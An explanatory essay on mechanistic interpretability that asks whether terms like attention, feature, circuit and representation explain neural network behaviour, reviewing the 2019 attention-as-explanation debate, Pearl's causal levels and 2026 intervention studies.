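# Do "attention", "representation", "circuit" and "feature" explain what neural networks do?

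## The four terms, and the difference between explaining and redescribing

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the layout of the network, but they do not write the method that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, and for large networks nobody knows that method in full. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the method by examining and altering the computation inside the network.

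Researchers rely on four words to describe what neural networks do. They say that a language model *attends* to a word in its input, that it holds a *representation* of a concept, that a *feature* for the concept becomes active, and that a *circuit* carries out the task. Each word has a technical meaning, and anyone with access to the model can check whether it applies. Each also has an everyday meaning that sounds like an explanation. Whether the statements explain anything depends on how much of the everyday meaning the technical one supports.

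### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the design behind the language models that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a short film review such as "The film was not good", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, there are five. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer then alters these vectors, keeping one for each position in the sentence. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the input, whereas the parameters stay the same for every input.

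A layer has two parts, and the first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three parameter matrices, which yields three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. Stack the queries of all positions into a matrix Q, one row per position, and do the same with the keys (K) and the values (V). The head then computes

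softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ is a table of scores in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. This gives the attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so each position's average covers only that position and earlier ones.

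For example, suppose *d* is 4 and the query at "good" has dot products of 0, 2, 0, 6 and 2 with the keys of the five tokens. Dividing by √*d*, which is 2, gives 0, 1, 0, 3 and 1, and softmax turns these into about 0.04, 0.10, 0.04, 0.73 and 0.10. The value vector from "not" therefore has a weight of 0.73 in this head's average at "good".

A fourth matrix stretches the result back to full length, and the model adds it to the vector already at that position. Then comes the second part of the layer, a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, multiplies by another matrix, and again the model adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the whole layer in two lines,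 leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds its contribution to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus all contributions so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes transformers unusually easy to study, because one can remove a single contribution and see what changes. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the prompt ends by asking whether the review is positive or negative, the probabilities of those two words serve as the model's rating.

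### Two senses of each term

An attention weight is a defined quantity. The weight from "good" to "not" was 0.73, and everyone who runs the model on that sentence will get the same figure. Saying "The model looked at 'not' when it judged 'good'" also suggests that the negation mattered to the rating, which the weight alone doesn't establish. The value vector at "not" may be close to zero, in which case the head adds little from that position despite the high weight. Later layers may not use what the head added. Beyond the first layer, the vector at the position of "not" no longer represents that word alone, because earlier heads have mixed in information from neighbouring words. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how well the weights track influence despite these problems.

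"Representation" has a loose and a strict use. In machine learning papers it often means any intermediate pattern of activations, whatever the pattern does. Philosophers reserve the word for a component of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and so to drive suitable behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out this double use in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and presume that engineers chose the word with the strict sense in mind. In the loose sense, the model trivially represents the review at its twelfth layer, because the layer contains numbers. The strict sense requires some pattern in those numbers that carries the information "negative review" and that later layers use as such.

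The word "feature" is ambiguous to begin with, because researchers use it both for a thing in the network and for a thing in the world. Williams and colleagues separate the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal item that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations. The *content* is what the vehicle is about, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers write "we found a sentiment feature", they may mean that they found a direction, a topic to which the model is sensitive, or a match between the two, which is the interesting claim.

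Even when "feature" refers to a vehicle, it can mean several things. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for stricter causal language in the field, lists four: a single neuron, a direction, an element learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a node in a circuit. The field moved away from single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. According to one popular hypothesis, superposition, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. An SAE is an auxiliary network used to separate these features. It rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and a person or another language model then labels each direction.

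Definitions of "feature" differ in how much they require. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations and leave it to experiment to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Under their definition, researchers can call a direction a "negation feature" only after altering it and seeing negation-related behaviour change. In the same survey, they warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory, so everyday usage is looser than the stricter definition.

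Finally, we can draw the model's computation as a graph in which the boxes are heads, feed-forward layers or features, and the arrows show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a selection of these boxes and arrows. For the film review, it might consist of a head that moves information from "not" to "good", a feed-forward layer that combines the two, and a later head that carries the result to the last position. Any selection counts as a subgraph, but the explanatory claim is that the selected parts produce the model's output and the others matter little.

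Barez and colleagues separate two lines of research on circuits. In one, the researcher defines a capability by a set of prompts that exercise it, and judges a circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on that set. In the other, the researcher traces how features interact on a single prompt to produce a single decision. Neither the set nor the single prompt covers all the ways English speakers negate things, yet it is easy to call a circuit found by either method "the circuit for negation".

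### Dormitive virtues and wishful names

In the third interlude of Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a chief physician asks a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. Philosophers use this answer as the standard example of an explanation that only renames what it should explain. It does have some content, because it places the cause in the opium rather than in the time of day the patient takes it. But hardly anything else follows from it. A pharmacologist would say that morphine in the opium binds to certain receptors on nerve cells. If so, a drug that blocks those receptors should reverse the effect, and naloxone does.

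Suppose a researcher notices that a direction is active on reviews the model rates as negative, labels it the "negative-sentiment feature", and does nothing else. The sentence "The model rated the review as negative because its negative-sentiment feature was active" is then a redescription, a statement that renames the behaviour and implies nothing further that anyone could test. It resembles the answer in Molière that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The sentence may still be true, and later work may give it testable implications.

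Computer scientists have made their own version of the complaint for fifty years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked the habit of giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later took up the phrase in an essay, and the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage. McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

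*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site, discusses an example from McDermott in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link from a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looked "much more dubious" to McDermott. The essay goes further and has the reader replace all the English names at once. The HAPPINESS node never contained anything except its name, and English-speaking readers had been supplying its meaning.

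The renaming test also applies to neural networks, with one important difference. In 1976 the programmer typed in the symbol's name, and the symbol had no connection to happy people. A direction in a trained network's activation space is connected to the input, because the network computes its value from the words, and a researcher labels it afterwards based on some evidence. Renaming therefore leaves more of the claim intact. "The negation feature was active at 'not'" becomes "direction G0412 had the value 3.1 at the fourth token", which is a measurement, and a useful one if G0412 is also high at "never", "hardly" and "fails to". Renaming removes the label's implication that the direction responds to those other words too, which the researcher has to test.

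"Attention" does worse on this test, although it is the best defined of the four terms. The designers of the architecture chose the word as a name for a weighted average. If we call the weights G7, the claim about the film review becomes that the value vector from the fourth position entered an average with a G7 of 0.73. No one would conclude from this alone that the model had taken the negation into account. Replacing "circuit" with a meaningless symbol removes the suggestion of an engineered part with a purpose, and leaves a list of components and the results of cutting or isolating them. The loose sense of "representation" passes the test unchanged because it suggests nothing extra that could be lost. The strict sense survives only if someone can show that later layers use the pattern.

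### What a mechanistic explanation contains

Philosophers of science largely agree on what the candidate should have said. As Williams and colleagues summarise it, a mechanistic explanation identifies the entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains the phenomenon. They contrast this with descriptive models, which may capture a regularity exactly without identifying its causes. The chief virtue of a mechanistic explanation is that it supports intervention, because someone who knows which parts do what can say how to change the outcome.

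In the review example, the parts would be particular heads and feed-forward layers. Their activities might be moving the information that a "not" is present and reversing the contribution of the adjective next to it. The organisation would be the order of these activities and the connections between the parts. If that account is right, disabling the head should make the model treat "not good" much like "good" but leave its rating of "terrible" alone. The second half of this prediction is at least as informative as the first. Damage to almost any important part of a network makes its output worse, so a change in the rating of "not good" could have many causes, but far fewer if the change is confined to negated sentences.

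Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how biologists arrive at such accounts and recommend the same procedure for AI. The researcher first decomposes the behaviour into sub-functions, such as detecting a negation, judging the adjective and combining the two. The researcher then localises each sub-function by assigning it to a part of the system that may implement it, and finally tries to reconstruct the system from the functional description. In practice, researchers repeat these steps many times, using experimental manipulations to correct their guesses. A mere label should fail at the reconstruction step, because a list of names is not enough to reconstruct a working process.

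Kästner and Crook also want explanations to help us anticipate what a system will do with new kinds of input, which many explanation methods do not. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanies them online. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A standard explanation tool would highlight the label as the influential region of the image, but that does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, one would expect written labels to cause errors with many objects, including ones that nobody has tried. Using the neurons to predict the effect of an untried label is worth much more than fitting an explanation to the failure afterwards.

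None of this requires the account to reach down to individual parameters. Williams and colleagues note that biologists find mechanisms nested within mechanisms, and that no level has a special claim to the title. An account in terms of whole attention heads can be perfectly mechanistic even though each head has inner workings of its own. (Whether a network has one correct division into parts is a further question, on which realists and pragmatists disagree.)

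### Three levels of causal question

"Produces" is a causal word, and causal claims vary in strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues use his scheme to work out what each interpretability method can show. Film reviews can illustrate all three levels.

The lowest level is association, such as whether sentiment can be read from the activations at some layer. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the activations come from layer 12 and the probe is a logistic regression, which computes σ(w·a + b). It multiplies the activations *a* by learned coefficients *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability with the function σ. If the probe labels 92 per cent of unseen reviews correctly, the researcher may say that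 sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. The result does not justify the stronger claims that "the model represents sentiment at layer 12" or "layer 12 computes sentiment".

This is because the probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the model. Activations at layer 12 derive from the words of the review, so they will normally retain some trace of "dreadful" or "superb", whether or not anything downstream depends on it. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as confounding, where earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations under study and the output. The activations and the output would then be correlated even if the activations had no effect on the output.

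At the second level, intervention, the researcher alters layer 12 and checks whether the ratings change, on average over many reviews. *Ablation* does this by replacing a component's contribution with zeros or with its average value. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, say from "The film was very good" into "The film was not good". *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way. In Pearl's notation, the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of a rating *y* after setting the activations *h* to some chosen value h̃, with the ordinary probability p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set *h* rather than only recording it, as the probe did.

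If the two probabilities differ, intervening on this layer changes ratings under the conditions of the test. This is a causal finding, but it doesn't show that the layer is "the sentiment mechanism", because other routes through the network may have the same effect. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a successful patch shows that changing these components is sufficient to shift the output, but leaves open whether the components are necessary. With steering, a direction that raises ratings may represent politeness or enthusiasm as well as sentiment, so the researcher can change the output without knowing exactly which of these is responsible. The average over one set of film reviews also doesn't show how the intervention would affect restaurant reviews.

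The third level concerns whether the model would have rated a particular review differently if its internal sentiment had been different. An average cannot settle this. Suppose the model rates 40 of 100 reviews as positive, and an intervention raises that number to 60. Twenty reviews may have changed from negative to positive while the other 80 stayed the same, or 40 may have changed to positive and 20 to negative. The average rises by 20 points in both cases, so a researcher who has only the average cannot tell whether the rating of the review in question changed.

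Following Pearl, Joshi and colleagues break the counterfactual into three steps: inferring the background factors that produced the observed run, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching supplies only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in the field are claims about interventions stated in more ambitious language.

With a neural network, unlike a patient or an economy, the researcher can run the same review again with the same parameters, overwrite the activation, and read off exactly what this input would have produced. That seems enough for a claim about the numbers, and Joshi and colleagues themselves allow a conclusion about the particular run. But a claim about sentiment, such as what would have happened "had the model taken the review to be positive, with everything else equal", also requires the researcher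 to know which part of the vector is sentiment and which part is everything else. The rerun doesn't show this. The terms "representation" and "feature" are supposed to identify the part that is sentiment, so the claim depends on whether there is enough evidence to justify using them.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often published papers claim more than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and graded each for both the level its method can establish and the level its wording suggests. They counted "predicts" and "is decodable" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third level. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had wording stronger than the method. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because they described a patching result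 in the language of mechanism, and 12.4 per cent of all claims were two levels too strong. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 0.64, compared with 0.35 for applied work.

These figures are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main grading, and people oversaw the fact-checking of only 12 of the 50 papers against the originals. When seven language models graded the same claims independently, their agreement on the strength of the wording was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The rate also depends heavily on reading "represents" as a strong causal claim, when many authors may mean only "is decodable from". Recoding the most conventional phrases lowers it to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, and that their result does not show the underlying findings to be unreliable. It does suggest that a reader cannot tell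 from the verb what the experimenters did.

### Four demands on an explanation

So using these terms is not enough to explain what a network does, and the explanation has to be supported by evidence. The points above lead to four requirements, which apply to all four terms.

**The claim predicts something new.** The dormitive virtue failed to do this. A researcher who says that direction G0412 is a negation feature should be able to predict how the direction will behave on sentences that weren't used to choose the label, preferably ones of a different kind, such as double negatives or sarcasm.

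**It predicts the effects of intervention.** If the direction does what its label describes, altering it should change how the model handles negation by roughly the expected amount and leave unrelated behaviour mostly intact. Accurate decoding alone cannot show this.

**It beats a null model.** A null model is a comparison network known to lack the mechanism, such as one with random parameters. If the same method finds equally convincing "negation features" there, the finding reflects the method rather than the network being studied. This is a practical risk, since Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic scores for feature labels were high even on random structure.

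**It beats simpler rivals.** A count of words like "not" and "dreadful" in the review might predict the model's rating as well as the probe does, or a plain request in the prompt might shift the output as well as steering does. Barez and colleagues similarly ask whether safety tasks could be done just as well without looking inside the model. A claim about the internals can lose to such a rival and still be true. We still learn something about the model from a direction that reliably moves ratings, even if one line of instruction moves them further, but someone who only wanted to move the ratings would do better to write the instruction.

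## Tests that replace or alter attention weights

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the three tokens of a very short review attention weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With all the weight on the first token, the output score would be 0.1. With all of it on the second it would be 2.0, and with all of it on the third −1.0. A score above zero counts as a positive review. The actual score is the weighted average:

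0.70 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 2.0 + 0.10 × (−1.0) = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37

The first token has by far the largest weight and contributes the least. If a researcher replaces the weights with 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48, the contributions become 0.01, 0.84 and −0.48, which again add up to 0.37. Someone who saw both sets of weights as heatmaps would conclude from the original set that the classifier relied on the first token, and from the new set that it relied most on the third, which pushes the score down.

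Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, derive the formula behind this example. A simple attention classifier averages one vector *h* per token using the weights α, multiplies the average by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*. Because the weights add up to 1, the last two steps can move inside the sum:

W(Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

The bracket on the right is the score the model would give if token *i* had all the weight. Each token's contribution is αᵢ times this bracket, but a heatmap shows only αᵢ. How much this matters in practice depends on how the brackets vary between tokens in real models.

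### The 2019 experiments

The dispute over whether attention explains predictions began with models that are no longer widely used. Most were text classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text one token at a time in both directions and carries a running state, so the vector it produces at each position can depend on every word in the text. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final step turns the average into a prediction. Papers on such models often showed the weights over the words as a heatmap, at least implying that the most heavily weighted words were the reason for the output.

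Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention heatmaps correctly showed which words mattered to a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both on classifying sentiment, news topics and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

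For the first test, they used two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, or how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

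On IMDB film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, which means they ranked about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order (ignoring ties). On posts from 20 Newsgroups, where the task was to tell baseball from hockey, τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, hardly better than chance. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low agreement, because every word may have influenced each of its states, but the heatmap shows the attention weights on those states as if they belonged to the original words.

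Jain and Wallace accept that τ is a flawed measure because a long text contains hundreds of irrelevant words whose order is noise, which lowers τ. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, and on average those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Attention and gradients may still agree on the top few words and differ only on the rest.

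For the second test, they first shuffled each text's weights among its words at random 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally held a large share of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model had put heavy weight on "waste", and the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead while the output stayed at 0.01.

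The one clear exception was the task of finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where altering the weights on positive cases did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few tokens are enough to identify the diagnosis. In the formula, this would mean that a few brackets are very different from the others, so the prediction depends heavily on which brackets get the weight.

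Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used topic and review-rating tasks with five or ten classes. Removing the largest weight usually shifted the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the predicted class stayed the same. This surprised them because many of these models spread their final attention over ten sentences or fewer. Part of the explanation may be that a question about sport contains several sentences about sport, any of which is enough to classify it.

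They also removed items one at a time, in the order given by a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often did better than ranking by the weights themselves. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The three-token example shows how this can happen. The gradient of its score with respect to each weight is the bracket, so the gradient ranking removes the second token first, and after rescaling the score falls to −0.04, which flips the decision. The attention ranking removes the first token first. This raises the score sharply to 1.0, further from a flip, and the decision changes only after a second removal.

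The encoder mattered here too. Decisions flipped sooner when the encoder let each word draw only on its close neighbours, and much sooner without any encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder conclusion than the one in the other paper's title.

### The reply and what survives it

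Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set new weights for each text separately, independently of those parameters. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so a search that can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only the classifier's single output number should usually succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that they considered fairer.

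In the first test, they trained the same BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If this model does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test of what attention explains. On the two news datasets, it did about as well. On 20 Newsgroups, for example, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.934 with uniform weights and 0.942 with learned ones. So the lowest correlations in the original study came from a task where attention barely helped.

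The second test trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to measure how much attention weights normally vary. The weights varied little for short film-review sentences (SST), so very different adversarial weights are unusual there. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the adversarial weights for those patients are less remarkable.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used frozen attention weights from a trained BiLSTM in a simpler model that sees each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. For the fourth test, they trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while producing different attention weights. They also put the adversaries' attention weights into the simpler model.

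| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

All figures are F1 scores. The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, most on diabetes. The adversaries' weights did much worse on three of the four, and on the film reviews they were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to show that the original weights encode something real about which words matter.

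That seems right, but the result is about the words in the dataset. It doesn't establish that the BiLSTM based its own predictions on those words, and the adversaries are a counterexample to any such inference. On IMDB, the adversary whose weights were such poor guides had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's, even though its weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Most likely, its recurrent encoder had carried the information about sentiment to whichever positions received the weight.

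The uniform-weights test can also miss a particular model's dependence on attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a model trained without learned attention can do well on 20 Newsgroups. But when Tutek and Šnajder let similar models learn attention and made the weights uniform only afterwards, the score dropped by 10 to 35 points out of 100, depending on the type of attention. A particular model may therefore depend on attention even if the task doesn't require it, and an explanation is supposed to be about the particular model.

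Tutek and Šnajder also explain why overwriting the weights often changes so little. They calculated the bracket for each token and found that in ordinary BiLSTMs most tokens, including neutral ones, led to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Averaging nearly equal numbers gives nearly the same result whatever the weights are. They then added a training penalty that kept each token's vector close to the original word. Accuracy barely fell, neutral words moved towards the middle of the scale, and predictions became far more sensitive to the weights. For the same type of attention, shuffling the weights on IMDB lowered the score by 43 points with the penalty and 13 without it. Across five datasets, shuffling lowered the unmodified models' scores by 4 to 37 points, so the claim that scrambled attention hardly affects predictions was too strong even for BiLSTMs.

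The original finding of a weak correlation still holds, at least for encoders that mix information between words. So does the finding that very different weights can give the same predictions, since adversaries trained as complete models reproduced it, although they lost accuracy on some datasets. The inference from these findings to "attention is not explanation" is weaker. The model in the three-token example still computed the first set of weights, and the second set shows that the weights alone don't determine which token drove the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. A heatmap may be plausible without being faithful, and they advise caution to anyone who wants the one faithful explanation from it. Jain and Wallace's title is too general for their own results, because the weights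 did much better where each vector still stands for a single word or a few words determine the prediction.

### Why weights are harder to read in transformers

The same problem occurs in every head of every layer in a transformer. A head multiplies the value vector at one position by the attention weight and adds the result at another position. The head from the review "The film was not good" has a weight of 0.73 on "not" and 0.10 on "film". If the value vector had length 0.2 at "not" and 5 at "film", the head would add a vector of length 0.15 from "not" and one of length 0.50 from "film". In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues suggested reporting this length, α‖v‖, instead of the weight α, a method called norm-based attention analysis.

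The product is a better measure of how much a head moves, but like the weight it can't be negative, so it can't show whether a token supports the prediction or opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often this matters by removing the input with the largest weight and checking whether the model became less confident, as it should if that input had supported the prediction. With raw attention, the model became more confident in 31 per cent of cases on Yelp reviews, 28 per cent on news topics and 40 per cent on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which does have a sign, reduced these rates to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. The norm-based version was among the worst methods in their comparison, along with raw attention. It can still be useful for measuring how much a head moves,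 but explaining why the model gave a particular answer also requires knowing whether each token supported or opposed it.

Depth makes attention weights harder to interpret. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a weight describes only one moment in the computation, possibly after earlier layers have mixed information between words. Preliminary results from Tutek and Šnajder suggest how large the effect might be. With one recurrent layer, shuffling the attention weights on top lowered scores by between 4 and 14 points on four datasets. With three layers, the drop was at most 1.4 points. They warn that these runs are far from conclusive, and LSTMs are not transformers, but the results fit the idea that the placement of the final weights matters less when earlier layers do more mixing.

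Finally, heads in language models put a lot of weight on tokens that carry little information. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many models put the surplus on the first few tokens, whatever they are, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found this effect while measuring how attention falls off with distance. In the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight fell steeply and then levelled off, and at 80 to 95 tokens back it was only 10 to 13 per cent of its value at a distance of five. At exactly 100 tokens it rose to 3.7 times that value, because their sampling had landed on the first token of the text. A heatmap would show that token as the most important one,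 although its main role may be to take up surplus weight.

### Input attribution as an alternative

Most people who look at attention heatmaps want to know which input words mattered to the output. Bastings and Filippova argue that they should then use methods designed to answer that, usually called input-attribution or saliency methods. The simplest is to blank out a word and rerun the model, which gives

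f(x) − f(x with word *i* set to zero)

where *f* is the score for the predicted class. It needs one extra run per word. A cheaper method multiplies the gradient of *f* with respect to a word's input vector by that vector, which takes a single backward pass through the network for all the words at once. The multiplication matters. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, how much the output would change if the input did, whereas the product estimates what this word contributed to this prediction. When the output has levelled off, though, the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that was decisive. Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one.

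These methods follow the whole path from the words to the output, including the feed-forward layers and every mixing step, which no single table of attention weights can do. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers grade attention by comparing it with gradients, since if gradients are good enough to be the standard, one may as well use them. Computing the gradient takes one line of code, which weakens the usual defense that attention weights are easy to extract and take little compute.

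The results for text classifiers may not carry over to tasks that depend on attention. Bastings and Filippova mention work in which uniform weights badly damaged machine translation, while random weights hardly affected text classification. But even in translation, where researchers first drew attention heatmaps, another group matched words with their translations more accurately by using saliency than by using attention weights.

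Saliency methods also have weaknesses. A review with a blank in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the missing word was important. Gradient methods also sometimes get the direction of a word's effect wrong. Integrated gradients failed Liu and colleagues' removal test in 4 per cent of cases for one model and 23 per cent for another. The larger limitation for explaining a mechanism is that all these methods only give each word a score. Even perfect scores for the film review would mark "not" and "good" as important without showing how the model combined them. Bastings and Filippova make much the same point, and they consider studying what attention does inside the model a legitimate goal in its own right. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how that study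 moved from reading weights to removing whole heads, which treats heads as parts of a circuit.

### Language models in 2026

The 2019 experiments used classifiers with one attention layer, so it was unclear whether their conclusions would hold for models that generate text. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on this, one from observation and one from intervention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when an instruction tells a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was under the most pressure to produce the word, average attention weights were nearly the same whether it obeyed or failed. "Do not" received 0.006 either way, and the forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The average therefore can't explain why the model obeys or fails. Because it is taken over all the heads in a layer and then over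 layers, it could hide a single head that behaves quite differently in the two cases. The paper treats attention weights as a sign of how information is routed, which leaves open what the model does with that information.

Dangal and Shakya changed attention weights to test the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) act as relays that help a model keep hold of earlier context. If function tokens do this by receiving attention, giving them more should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to each function token's score before the softmax in every head and layer. They tried this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2, all small models not trained as assistants. They also checked that the weights had changed, so that a lack of effect on behaviour would be informative. With the largest constant, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose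 by 16 per cent in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 per cent in the smaller LLaMA (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

The models did not behave as the idea predicted. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 percentage points on the researchers' measure, but this result comes from only two random seeds. OPT improved by 1.6 points on average over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at longer ones, which the researchers count as a net effect of about zero. They conclude that average attention describes what the model is doing without controlling it, and that function tokens matter through the information stored at their positions. In support, they found that inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries, which creates new positions for the model to compute with, helped several of the models. They inserted the control tokens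 at random places, however, so some of the benefit may come from the location and not from the comma.

This is the right kind of experiment, because it changes the supposed cause, confirms the change and then examines the behaviour, but the manipulation was weak. The 16 to 24 per cent is a relative increase in a small number, so it amounts to about a quarter of a percentage point of a head's attention per token. It is also smaller than expected. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before rescaling, so a head with 30 per cent of its attention on function tokens should have ended up with about 76 per cent. Perhaps the function tokens already held most of the attention, or averaging diluted the effect. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that sinks might have absorbed it at 40 to 90 tokens, where the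 lack of effect matters most.

A second argument in the same paper doesn't work. Dangal and Shakya gave the models several made-up facts and tested whether they could retrieve the right one. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5 per cent. They present this as evidence against the view that fading attention limits retrieval. But attention faded faster in the LLaMA model than in OPT, so the model that kept more attention on distant tokens also retrieved facts better, as we would expect if that view were right. The comparison can't settle the matter either way, because it covers so few models and they also differ in size, design and training data.

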